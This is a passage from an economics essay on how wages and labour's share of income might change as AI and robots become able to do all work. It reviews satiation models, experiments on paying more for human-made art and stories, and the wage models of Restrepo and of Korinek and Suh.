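Now suppose that machines can give concerts too, that audiences don't care who performs, and that machines give nine performances for every one by a person. *K* is still 10. There are now 10 units of performance instead of 1, so the value of one more drops from e^−1 to e^−10. People spend 100e^−10 on machine-made goods and 10e^−10 on performances, and human performers receive a tenth of the spending on performances. Labour's share falls from 99% to 1/110, or about 0.9%. People are as satiated with machine-made goods as before, but this no longer helps workers, because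 what they sell is no longer scarce.

Spending on human work also depends on how income is distributed. When *K* is 5, someone with an average income spends about half of it on human work. At the same prices, someone with less than 38% of the average income spends nothing on human work, because machine-made goods are a better use of a small budget. The richest people spend about five-sixths of their income on human work. Small payments to people who had lost their jobs would therefore do little to create work for others in this economy.

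### New goods and the ceiling on wants

Trammell doesn't expect labour's share to rise to 99%, or even to stay where it is, mainly because people keep inventing new goods. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, when most people produced horses, cheese and yurts and very few sang for a living. The economists could have argued that people would eventually have enough of these goods, while a song would always take a singer the same time, so almost all spending would one day go to singers. A thousand years later, singers receive almost none of it. People with enough horses would have preferred a song to twice as many horses, but they would also have preferred a car or a smartphone to more horses.

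In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Trammell makes the same point with the example of an economy that produces only horses. Five horses are better than one, but no number of horses would give anyone the life of a middle-class American today. Any given set of goods can provide only so much well-being, and new goods raise that limit.

The Forethought essay adds this to the formula by replacing the fixed limit of 10 with a number *N* that can grow:

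u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^−L)

Suppose *K* and *N* both start at 10, and machines then produce ten times as many goods. The table shows how labour's share depends on what happens to the ceiling.

| | K | N | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 9% |
| More of the same goods | 100 | 10 | 99% |
| New goods triple the ceiling | 100 | 30 | 9% |
| New goods raise the ceiling tenfold | 100 | 100 | 1% |

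The ceiling has to rise only about threefold to cancel the whole benefit workers would get from satiation. But pay doesn't have to fall when the share does. In the last row, a unit of work buys as many machine-made goods as it did at the start, and those goods are better.

Trammell supports this argument with the history of single products. Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth now, because other companies invented new drinks. If they had only made more of one rival drink, buyers would have tired of it and Coke's share would have risen. He also cites the economist Hubmer's 2023 study of the American labour share. At any given time, richer Americans spend a larger part of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour to produce, but labour's share of income fell as the country got richer because firms kept finding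 new uses for machines.

The Mongolian example is good evidence that people keep finding new things to want. It is weaker evidence about human work, because singing is only a small part of what people might prefer to get from other people, and care or teaching could turn out differently. For most of that thousand years, making each new good also took a lot of human work. Cars and smartphones took spending away from singers but created jobs for mechanics and engineers, whereas in the last row of the table, machines make all the new goods.

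### Uses that may never run out

Even without new consumer goods, some uses of machines might never satiate. Trammell's list includes contests, longer life, research and philanthropy.

In a contest, success depends on having more than a rival. Suppose two companies are suing each other and the one that does more legal work is more likely to win. If AI lets both do ten times as much, neither gains an advantage, but neither can go back to doing less without putting itself at a disadvantage. The price of legal work might fall to a tenth and total spending on it stay the same. Trammell applies the same reasoning to marketing, cybersecurity and war. Some contests have a limit, though. If extra legal work stops affecting the verdict beyond some point, companies will eventually spend less on it. But in a war where the larger force nearly always wins, countries might spend an ever larger share of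 income on weapons.

Demand for longer life may not run out, because another healthy year can be as valuable as the one before it. Research can also require a great deal of money if new ideas get harder to find. In that case, doubling research spending less than doubles the flow of useful new goods, and it can make sense to spend a growing share of income on research.

Philanthropy could have the same effect, because a donor who wants nothing more for themselves may still want to help others. Trammell's example is a donor who wants to create happy artificial minds and values each additional one as much as the last. If such donors always value another unit of machine-made goods at 0.1, because they can give it away, its price can't fall below 0.1. In Trammell's original example, labour's share would then be 27% instead of 99% when *K* is 10, and less than 4% when *K* is 100.

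These wants reduce labour's share even if nobody replaces the human singers, because the total value of machine output keeps growing. People could also spend money on other scarce things, such as minerals and natural beaches, instead of on human work.

New goods and wants like these make it look unlikely that people will have everything they want any time soon, but they don't guarantee jobs. If machines can do the research, run the trials and make the drugs, people could want longer lives without limit and keep paying for more machines to provide them, without hiring anyone.

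## Whether people will pay for work because a human does it

Even if machines discover new drugs and run the trials, a patient may want a person to explain the diagnosis. Trammell uses the term "human-intrinsic goods" for goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. If people spend enough on these goods, workers will still have paid work after machines can do everything else.

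Imas argues in *What Will Be Scarce?* (2026) that demand for human work could support a large part of the workforce. As AI makes commodities cheap, he expects people to spend more of their money in the "relational sector", which includes education, care, hospitality, therapy and premium local services. Many existing jobs already combine this kind of work with other tasks. A doctor, for example, spends much of the day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. If machines take over those tasks, talking to patients becomes most of what the doctor sells, and the doctor has more time to do it well. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but thinks it will remain substantial.

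This is also his answer to the comparison with horses. Farmers didn't mind when tractors replaced horses, because the harvest was the same. A therapy session without a human therapist may be worth less to the client, and his argument depends on how much less.

### What buyers pay for a human maker

In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human. Saying so did not commit them to paying, and experiments with real money have given mixed results.

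*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) describes auctions held by Graelin Mandel and Imas in which bidders did best by offering exactly what an artwork was worth to them. People bid less for art they believed involved AI, and even a little AI lowered bids disproportionately. Imas has also described an experiment in which people paid much more for a human-made art print than for an AI-made one when only one copy existed. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI print stayed the same. He thinks buyers wanted a connection with the artist, which mass production weakens. If so, the premium is larger for one-off work, which takes many more hours of human labour than copies do.

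Part of any premium for human work may come from owning what others can't have. Imas and Madarász (2024) found in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* that people offered more for a good when experimenters barred more of the other participants from getting it. Chicago Booth puts the premium for exclusivity at 50% or more. But buyers can also get exclusivity from goods that provide almost no work for people, such as old paintings.

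Two other experiments found no clear premium for human work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They let half of the readers believe that Brown had written it and told the other half that ChatGPT had. Halfway through, they stopped the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending. Readers who were told that ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but both groups offered about 18 cents, differing by 0.2 cents. Both groups were also willing to do about the same amount of typing to see the ending. Even the 37% of readers who said they would pay more for human writing didn't do so. But these readers were already halfway through the story, and someone choosing a book in a shop might care more about the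 author.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) created a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Human designers gave instructions to an AI coding agent over three rounds, trying the game after each one. An AI also designed games alone, with a single set of instructions and no chance to try the result. Buyers could then pay up to $1 to play one of the new games for at least a minute instead of the plain game it was based on. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. The AI's games also beat those of 180 people who worked in creative industries. They had expected buyers to offer 17 cents less for the AI's games than for their own.

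Telling buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game made little difference. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. The reported significance test implies a margin of error of about 6 cents either way on that 0.8-cent change, so the experiment could have missed a premium of several cents for human work. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their money didn't help either.

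The games experiment may not contradict the art auctions, because its human designers also used AI, and even a little AI might remove most of the premium for human work. That would be a problem for Imas's argument, in which people keep their jobs by doing the human part while machines do the rest. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* also reports that people marked down art with an AI label even when the AI had only assisted a human artist. Patients may not mind, though, if a doctor uses software to fill in forms. None of these experiments tested care, teaching or therapy, which matter most to the argument.

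### Knowing that a person did the work

Workers benefit from a premium for human work only if buyers can tell who did it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a human or an AI. People's favourites tended to be pictures they believed a human had made, but the two pictures they most often chose as favourites were both by AI. In the games experiment, buyers who didn't know who had designed a game put the chance that it was by a human at 59% for AI games and 58% for human ones.

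McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want systems that certify what a person contributed, with records that workers can take from one platform to another. Certification could protect honest sellers from machine-made imitations, but it can't make buyers prefer human work if they don't already. It is less necessary for a haircut or a concert, where customers can see the person working, as long as robots can't pass for people.

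### From small experiments to a much richer economy

These experiments measure what people will pay for today's products with today's incomes. Abel and Johnson compared identical stories, but in future people may be choosing between a human service and a much better machine service. A 10% premium for human work of equal quality would then do little to help human workers.

But small premiums today could also understate future demand. Someone with little time or money for games may not pay even 5 cents extra for a human designer. If machine-made goods became almost free and the same person had all the games they wanted, they might spend a large part of their income on human company, as in Trammell's numerical example. An experiment with a 50-cent bonus can't show whether people would do this.

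The results may also depend on how familiar people are with AI and on whether others can see what they buy. People might choose human-made gifts to show that they care, even if they would choose the machine-made version for themselves.

### Sales in real markets

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large website that sells stock images, mostly to businesses. It began accepting AI images in December 2022 and required sellers to label them. The study covered 3.2 million images and 62,000 artists and producers, according to Stanford GSB. For legal reasons, the site still banned AI images in some categories, such as those showing brand names, so Goldberg and Lam could compare categories that allowed AI images with those that didn't. Where the site allowed them, total sales rose by 39%, but sales of non-AI images fell substantially and about 23% of their sellers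 left.

The site charged the same price for every image, so buyers who chose AI images weren't doing it to save money. This is good evidence that many business customers don't mind a machine-made picture. It is weaker evidence about people who buy art for themselves, since a company illustrating a web page has little reason to care who made the picture. The fixed price also meant that customers who did care couldn't pay more for human work.

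Fortune (2026) reports that buyers on CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, still favour human-made models about a year after the site began to accept AI-generated ones. But architects and game designers use these models in their own work, so they may prefer the human-made ones only because the quality is higher. If so, the preference would disappear as AI improved.

The handloom weavers show that craft work doesn't automatically become a luxury when machines arrive. McGurk and Khachaturov acknowledge this precedent but expect AI to be different because it competes in markets where people care who made something. Imas replies that most customers in the industrial revolution were too poor to pay for anything beyond the cloth itself. He may be right, but then his argument depends on customers being rich.

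### What richer households buy

Richer households devote a larger share of their spending to human labour. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, combined records of household spending with data on what each industry buys from the others to trace how much of the price of each good went to workers, including those at suppliers. An earlier version (Hubmer, 2018) found that labour's share of spending was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for households at the 90th percentile of income than for those at the 10th. Economic growth makes households richer, so it should have raised labour's share of income if nothing else had changed.

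The American labour share fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007. The quality-adjusted price of equipment and software was falling by 6.3% a year relative to consumer prices. Hubmer estimates that when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 1.35% more of it per unit of labour, so they spend more on capital relative to wages even though each machine costs less. Until the early 1980s, growing demand for labour-intensive goods roughly offset this effect. Then equipment prices began to fall faster, and the labour share fell.

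The main weakness of this evidence for Imas's purposes is that labour-intensive goods are not necessarily human-intrinsic. The price of a hotel room covers the work of cleaners, accountants and laundry staff, but guests may be happy for machines to do all of it. Hubmer's figures show that richer people buy things that currently take a lot of human work, but not that they want a human to do it.

Trammell uses a much narrower measure in his Forethought essay. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1% of American GDP, slightly less than mining, and wages in these industries come to less than 0.6% of GDP. Imas objects that performers are a poor guide to a wider sector that includes nurses, teachers and waiters. The 0.6% figure is too low, as he says, but including everything these workers earn would make it too high, because part of their pay is for tasks customers would happily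 leave to a machine. Imas says nobody has the data to separate that part from the rest, and suggests asking people what they would pay to keep a person in one part of a service if machines did everything else.

Imas also argues that rich people can already buy almost any automated product and still choose a lot of human service. Trammell replies that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human service since the Dark Ages, but that new goods drew spending away from it as everyone got richer, as in his Mongolian example. He seems right on this point, since a billionaire who hires a human tutor today can't yet choose the kind of AI tutor that might exist in 2050.

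### Competition for time

A machine can take a person's customers without imitating the person, if it offers something the customers like better. Trammell points out that people spend much more in total on films than on live theatre, although theatre tickets often cost more. Similarly, a rich passenger who prefers Waymo's driverless taxis wouldn't choose an Uber with a human driver even if the Uber ride were free.

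His Forethought essay expresses this with a formula for well-being:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

*L* is the fraction of their time that people spend on human services, *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *N* is the quality of those goods. Raising *L* from 0 to 1 gains a person 1 unit of benefit and loses them N(1 − e^−K) units. When *K* is 2, 1 − e^−K is about 0.86, so the loss exceeds the gain once *N* is above about 1.16. People then spend no time on human services, even if those services are free.

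The result is so extreme because, in the formula, the hundredth hour with a person is worth as much as the first. Replacing the final *L* with 2√L makes the first hours worth the most. People then spend 1/V² of their time on human services, where *V* is the value of time spent on machine-made goods. This share is 25% when *V* is 2 and 1% when *V* is 10, so it shrinks as machines improve but never reaches zero.

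Some human services don't compete for the customer's time. A nanny gives parents more free time, and a waiter can serve dinner without making it longer. But the time an activity takes can weaken even a very strong attachment to it. Trammell cites a 2026 argument by Yanagimoto that people have fewer children partly because the other ways to spend their time keep improving.

### Brands, chess and live sport

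Trammell also objects that being human works like a brand, and brands with a fixed identity usually lose market share as new products appear. Coca-Cola's original drink lost share even though nobody else could make it. In Italian-American neighbourhoods, Italian cooking has lost share as other kinds of food have arrived, even among people who still love it. Human-made goods could likewise stay unique while becoming a shrinking part of what people buy.

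People still spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, even though computers have been stronger than the best players since around the turn of the century. Trammell grants in his Forethought essay that even an enormous investment in machine entertainment might not produce anything people prefer to watching the footballer Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Spectators want to know which person will win, so a stronger robot is not a substitute.

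This is strong evidence that human-intrinsic goods exist and can survive direct competition, but weaker evidence against the brand objection, because a chess fan who would never watch two computers play might still give up chess for a video game. Live sport also hasn't become a large part of the economy, despite its fans' loyalty, and ticket sales are already included in the 1.1%.

### Work for most people or for a few stars

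How much work human services create depends on how many customers each worker serves at once. Suppose everyone spends 14 hours a week using such services. The table shows how much work this creates per person in the population if each service needs only one provider at a time.

| Service | Customers at once | Work per person each week |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy or personal care | 1 | 14 hours |
| School class | 20 | 42 minutes |
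| Concert | 1,000 | 50 seconds |
| Televised chess match | 1,000,000 | 0.05 seconds |

Chess and sport are the clearest cases of demand for human performers, but they create very little work per hour watched. One-to-one care could employ most adults part-time, but there is less evidence that people will always insist on a human. McGurk and Khachaturov note that some people have formed emotional bonds with chatbots such as Replika. They think human carers and therapists have a stronger position than human companions, because clients value a professional who chooses to pay attention and answers for mistakes. Laws that require a licensed person to take responsibility also protect some doctors' and lawyers' jobs, although governments can change those laws.

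McGurk and Khachaturov expect the human premium to be large but to support few jobs. They doubt that care workers, many of them women and migrants on low pay, would receive much of it. Trammell warns that much of it could go to a few stars instead.

Employment also depends on who receives the income from machines. If everyone receives a similar amount, people can buy one another's time, and someone who sells 14 hours of care a week can afford to buy about 14 hours of someone else's time. If instead 10 people out of 1,000 owned all the machines and the other 990 had only their labour to sell, each owner would have to employ 99 people to give them all full-time jobs. The owners could afford it, but might not want a 99th servant at any wage that person could live on. Several readers of Imas's essay raised this objection, and one compared the result to feudalism.

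Spending by richer households has created jobs in the past. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* estimates that such spending explains about half of the growth in low-skilled workers' share of working hours in the United States between 1980 and 2016. About a quarter of the overall effect came from greater income inequality and the rest from rising average incomes. Hubmer similarly found that greater inequality did far less than higher average incomes to raise demand for labour-intensive goods. In both cases most customers earned wages, so the results are a poor guide to an economy in which a few owners buy almost everything.

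Owners may also prefer to compete for status by owning more instead of employing more people. Trammell's examples include buying sports teams and founding rocket companies. Owners who reinvest their income will tend to accumulate more wealth than those who spend it on staff, so the owners who most want human service may control a shrinking share of the economy.

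## Models in which machines can do all work

In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, Arthur Lewis (1954) explained how output could grow without wages rising in a country where employers could hire as many people as they liked at the existing wage. More recent models replace these workers with machines that can do any work a person can. In most of them, labour's share of income becomes tiny, but their predictions for wages differ, largely because of different assumptions about what else is scarce.

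### When employers never run short of workers

Lewis had countries such as India, Egypt and Jamaica in mind. He divided an economy into a capitalist sector of factories, mines and plantations, and a subsistence sector of family farms, petty traders and casual workers. So many people shared the work in the subsistence sector that output would hardly fall if some of them left. He called the supply of labour "unlimited" when more people wanted jobs at the going wage than employers wanted to hire.

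Nobody will leave the family farm for a job that buys less than they already eat, so wages can't fall below farm incomes. In practice, employers usually had to pay at least 30% more than people could earn elsewhere. Suppose farming gives each person $2 a day and a factory pays $2.60. With 100 workers, the factory makes goods worth $500 a day, pays $260 in wages and keeps $240. If the owner reinvests the profits until the factory is twice as big, it makes goods worth $1,000 a day and keeps $480, but still pays each worker $2.60. Workers gain only because more of them have factory jobs, and profits make up a growing share of national income.

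Malthus worried that nobody would buy all the goods such profits could produce. Ricardo replied that owners would either consume their profits or use them to hire more people. Lewis agreed that this holds as long as owners don't hoard money, so his results don't depend on any limit to demand.

Robots available in any number at a fixed price would hold down wages in much the same way, and most of the gains would go to their owners. But being able to return to a farm also puts a floor under workers' wages, whereas machines put only a ceiling on them, as the androids did in D'Orlando's example.

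The process Lewis described ends when employers use up the surplus workers and have to raise pay. He calculated that if investing 3% of national income creates jobs for 1% more people, investing 12% can keep up with population growth of 4% a year, which was faster than almost any population was growing. Investment in machines that can do all work adds to the supply of labour instead of using up the surplus, so employers might never have to raise pay.

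Phenomenal World's *Against the Lewis Model* (2026) argues that ordinary machines have already had this effect. It follows Karl Marx in claiming that employers install machines when wages rise, which keeps re-creating a surplus of workers even in rich countries. Its evidence includes the average pay of American production workers, which almost doubled between 1948 and 1979 but rose only 11% over the next four decades. These workers lost bargaining power, but machines may not have been the main cause, since unions also shrank and imports grew in those years.

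### Labour that factories can make

Economists have equally good reasons to expect that extra workers will find useful work and that a product in heavy demand will get cheaper. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, points out that these expectations conflict once factories can make workers. He uses "AGI" to mean a package of chips, software, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious, skilled adults do, including starting companies.

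Economic reasoning about labour and about products gives opposite predictions for the price of AGI. When a population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new things to do and labour keeps its value. If the same is true of AGI, its price should stay high however much of it there is, and people could still earn a good living alongside it. The price of a product may jump for a while when demand grows, but firms then build more factories and learn to make it more cheaply. If AGI follows this pattern instead, its price should fall. Byrnes guesses that running it would cost well under $0.10 an hour, in which case people who had to compete with it probably couldn't earn enough to eat.

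He thinks both processes would happen at once, because firms can make huge profits by producing more AGI while it is expensive and by finding new uses for it while it is cheap. The price depends on which happens faster, but either way he expects the economy to grow by far more than 100% a year. Most economists find such growth unbelievable, but they face a trilemma because they can't consistently hold all three expectations that labour will keep its value, products will get cheaper and growth will stay normal.

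In the comments, one reader objected that a price can be high by one measure and low by another. A chip might earn a lot compared with the cost of food but still be worth a tiny fraction of a much larger economy. Another reader imagined an economy with 100 AIs for every person, where the unemployment rate is 1% but every human is unemployed. This example is a good reply to the lump-of-labour charge.

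Growth could also stop well short of an explosion if the economy ran out of land, energy or minerals. The trilemma doesn't show which of the three expectations is wrong, so we need a more precise model to work out what happens to wages.

### Counting people in units of compute

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, provides one. He is a Yale economist who studied robots with Acemoglu, and he sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. In his model, people and computers can both do any kind of work:

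X = L + Q/α

*X* is the amount of one kind of work, *L* is the part that people do, *Q* is the compute that firms use for it, and α is the compute needed to do one person's work. If α is 4 for tutoring, 10 tutors and 40 units of compute together do the work of 20 tutors.

Restrepo defines AGI as the point when α, the compute needed to do a unit of human work, is finite for every kind of work. He assumes that this point eventually arrives and that total compute grows without limit. For physical work, he counts energy as well as compute. He accepts that an AI therapist may lack the human touch but thinks enough compute could make up for it, so he gives such work a very high α.

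He also distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output can't grow forever unless the amount of bottleneck work grows too, or its value rises without limit. His likely examples include feeding people, producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. The rest of the economy can grow while the amount of supplementary work stays the same and its price doesn't soar. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps even academic economics.

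Firms eventually use compute for every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Suppose firms left all deliveries to people. Compute would keep producing more of everything else while the number of deliveries stayed the same, so the value of each delivery would rise until it exceeded the value of the compute needed to make it. Firms would then automate deliveries. The price of supplementary work never has to rise that far, so some kinds of it may still be done only by people.

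In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output *Y* is eventually

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU·H)

*Q* is now all the compute in the economy, and *A* is the output that one more unit of compute adds. *H* is the number of people with a particular skill. CEU, short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace one of those people in the most compute-intensive work they can do. The sign Σ means adding up CEU × *H* over all skills.

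The formula counts workers as additional compute because each one frees some compute for other uses. If replacing a plumber takes 10 units of compute, hiring a plumber is equivalent to adding 10 units. Before AGI, more computers could make people's work more valuable because people still had to do the tasks that computers couldn't. In this formula, extra compute raises output without making anyone's work more valuable.

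### Why pay stops rising while output grows

In a competitive market, people earn what their work adds to output, which here is

wage = A × CEU

No worker can charge more for long than it would cost to replace them with compute, because employers would buy the compute instead. Suppose an economy has 100 bookkeepers and 100 plumbers, and it takes 2 units of compute to replace each bookkeeper and 10 to replace each plumber. Together, the workers are equivalent to 1,200 units of compute. If a unit of compute adds $5 of output an hour, bookkeepers earn $10 an hour and plumbers earn $50. The table shows what happens as the amount of compute grows.

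| Units of compute | Output per hour | Total pay per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | $12,000 | $6,000 | 50% |
| 12,000 | $66,000 | $6,000 | 9% |
| 120,000 | $606,000 | $6,000 | 1% |

Pay doesn't fall, but the labour share does:

labour share = Σ CEU·H / (Q + Σ CEU·H)

The top of this fraction is fixed as long as the population is, while *Q* keeps growing, so the share tends to zero.

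The cost of the compute needed to replace workers also limits wages in supplementary work. If hotel staff cost more than that compute, hotels would automate their jobs, so people keep this work only because it pays less. Many people could therefore have jobs in hospitality and the arts, much as Imas expects, without their pay growing along with the economy.

Output grows at the same rate as compute, or faster if compute also does scientific research. In the second case, output grows at g(1 + 1/β), where *g* is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 20% a year, output grows by 30% a year. Restrepo's model has no explosive growth because he takes the growth of compute as given, whereas Byrnes expects a richer economy to build compute faster and faster.

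None of this requires demand to be satiated. Restrepo assumes that doubling all compute and labour doubles the value of output, so there is always something else worth making. Satiation would lower the ceiling on pay. A plumber earns $50 because the compute that would replace the plumber has other valuable uses. If people already had as much as they wanted of everything compute could make, those uses would be worth nothing, and so would the plumber's work. In Trammell's example, satiation made workers rich only because they sold something machines couldn't provide.

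### The no-AGI zone

Pay might stop growing at a very low level, but Restrepo proves that total wages can't fall below what they were before AGI. He asks what would happen if some workers moved to a "no-AGI zone" and kept producing as before.

Suppose a million workers each produced and earned $100 a day before AGI, and firms now pay them an average of $80. If 10,000 of them, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, move to the zone and work as they did before AGI, they produce $1 million a day. The rest of the economy loses the $800,000 a day that their work was adding, so total output rises by $200,000 a day. But in a competitive economy, somebody would already have made this profit by hiring people at $80 to produce $100 this way. Average pay therefore can't stay below $100.

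The proof applies only to average pay, so bookkeepers could lose most of their pay if plumbers gained enough to make up for it. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land is scarce too, competition for it can raise rents and leave people with less. A farmer who grows $120 of food a day and pays $20 in rent keeps $100. If a data centre offers the landlord $90, the farmer must match it to stay and keeps only $30.

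Restrepo acknowledges this exception but thinks AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that income from labour and land together would still rise. However, a farmer who rents land might not benefit from that rise.

The proof compares an economy with AGI to one with no compute. In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) say it is unclear whether workers would gain from full automation if the starting point were today's partly automated economy. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving the full value of what they add if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

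### How much compute would match every human brain

Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^15 to 10^18. The brains of 8 billion people can therefore do between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27 operations a second. To match them, computing capacity must grow by a factor of 8,000 to 8 million, or about 13 to 23 doublings. Elsewhere he gives a brain's lower figure as 10^16, which raises the minimum to about 16 doublings.

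If replacing each person took as much compute as a human brain, labour's share would be 50% when total compute matched that of all human brains. Seven more doublings of compute would bring the share below 1%. At 10^54 operations a second, the long-run limit he cites, the share would be less than one part in 10^26.

A brain's raw speed is only a rough guide to the compute needed to replace a worker. A calculator does arithmetic with far less computing than a brain uses, while a robot might need far more than a brain uses to repair a sink. The number of doublings needed could therefore be quite different from an estimate based on the brain's speed, but as long as compute keeps growing, this affects only how soon labour's share becomes tiny.

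### The point at which labour stops being scarce

Pay could also rise for a long time and then fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology advances, machines can do more of these tasks.

Dividing work this finely offers a reply to the argument that technology creates new tasks, because a new job can consist of old steps. Writing prompts for AI was a new job, but people already knew how to decide what they wanted, write it down, read the result and judge whether to try again. A machine that can do all these steps can do the new job from the start.

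Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the number of workers. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. Firms spread the capital over the automated tasks, giving each K/Φ, and spread the workers over the rest, giving each L/(1 − Φ). Labour is scarce while each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets workers. The two are equal when

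Φ = (K/L)/(1 + K/L)

Once machines can do a large enough share of tasks, too few human tasks remain to keep everyone busy, so some people work alongside machines at automated tasks. A worker then earns only what a unit of capital earns. Labour stops being scarce when machines can do half of all tasks if there is 1 unit of capital per worker, and 91% of tasks if there are 10 units.

The next table shows pay calculated for Korinek and Suh's example with 10 units of capital per worker, in which tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Pay with no automation equals 1.

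| Tasks machines can do | Capital per automated task | Workers per remaining task | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 83% | 12 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 88% | 11.4 | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| 91% | 11 | 11 | 1.0 |

In this model, automation first raises pay nearly sevenfold, then erases the entire gain as machines learn the next 8% of tasks. Someone who saw only the first three rows could reasonably conclude that automation always helps workers.

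Pay ends up at the level it would have reached with no automation, which is the level the no-AGI zone guarantees. Total wages can stay above that level and still fall far below today's. Korinek and Suh's simulations use starting values that match a labour share of 66%. Pay starts at about 1.40 and falls to 0.50 under full automation, a drop of nearly two-thirds.

More capital per worker moves the threshold further away, so pay depends on whether automation outpaces investment. The table shows the four simulations.

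| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Everything | Rises slightly, then collapses before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | Everything | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all of them | Collapses, then starts growing again around year 9 |

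If some tasks always remain for people, investment can keep wages rising despite automation. With the model's chosen values, capital eventually grows by 18% a year. Faster automation speeds up wage growth until machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18% wages collapse. No large economy has sustained such rapid growth in capital, and both thresholds would be lower if capital grew more slowly.

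Wages can fall even in the business-as-usual scenario if a resource is scarce. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. Each new machine adds less output because it has fewer minerals to work with, so investment slows and automation overtakes it. This happens even though there are always some tasks that machines can't do. It doesn't depend on satiation either, because people in the model always want to consume more.

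Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for people could keep labour scarce and wages growing. Slowing automation could also help workers, but the economy would lose a growing fraction of its potential output.

### Gradual and sudden falls in pay

Restrepo compares an economy that is short of computers with one that is short of methods for using them, and how suddenly pay falls depends on which is scarce. An interpreter, for example, might translate documents, handle phone calls and work in court, where the work is hardest to automate.

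If compute is scarce, AI may already be able to interpret in court, but using it there costs more than hiring a person. As compute grows, firms first automate document translation and then phone interpreting. Each time, interpreters' pay falls for a while, then recovers as they move to the remaining work. Courts start using AI only when the compute costs no more than an interpreter, so pay doesn't drop suddenly. Total wages across the economy rise throughout.

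Methods may be scarce instead of compute. If compute is plentiful but nobody has worked out how to automate court interpreting, interpreters may earn a large premium because only they can do it. When a researcher finds the method, courts switch at once and the premium disappears. Interpreters have no other work to move to, and their pay drops to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

The collapse in Korinek and Suh's first table is of this kind, since there is plenty of capital and pay is high only because machines can't yet do the remaining tasks. In real economies, the cost of compute would probably protect some occupations, and the lack of a method for automating them would protect others. High pay would do little to show which protection a worker has, because the work could be expensive to automate, or a breakthrough could be about to make automating it cheap.

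### If people keep one essential kind of work

In these models, workers have better prospects if machines can't do everything. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could ever replace athletes, but they point out that labour's share of income could tend to zero even if athletes kept their jobs. This result only requires AI to do enough kinds of work for output to keep growing, and sport can stay human without holding back the rest of the economy.

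An essential kind of work that only people could do would have a much larger effect. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, looks for one in physical work. The paradox, which takes its name from the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that things people find easy, such as crossing a cluttered room, can take far more computing than things they find hard, such as algebra. In his numerical example, the economy combines mental work *M* and physical work *P*:

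Y = M^0.5 × P^0.5

With this formula, mental and physical work each earn half of all income, however plentiful mental work becomes. If compute does all the mental work and only people can do the physical work, labour's share settles at 50%. Pay also rises with output, because the same workers share half of a growing income. But many office workers would have to retrain for physical jobs. If mental and physical work were harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes, labour's share would rise above 50%.

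But if machines can do physical work, even if it takes an enormous amount of compute, they eventually take it over as compute grows. In Bara's example, compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over mental work after 11.5 years, and labour's share drops from 100% to 50%. They take over physical work after about 92 years, and labour's share drops to zero. These dates are not forecasts, because the economy in the example has the equivalent of only 500,000 full-time workers.

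He presents his model as dropping the assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, but Restrepo never assumed this, since α already differs from task to task. Labour's share stays positive only if α is infinite for some essential task or compute stops growing, and either would contradict one of the original model's two premises.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that checking the machines' work is another essential task for people. It argues that AI agents working without enough human oversight would produce "counterfeit utility", output that looks valuable but damages the economy. People would "indeed be missed", because somebody has to decide what the machines should do, verify the results and accept liability. This is plausible until machines can check one another reliably. After that, people would still have to check results only if the law required it or nobody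 trusted the machines, not because compute couldn't do the checking.

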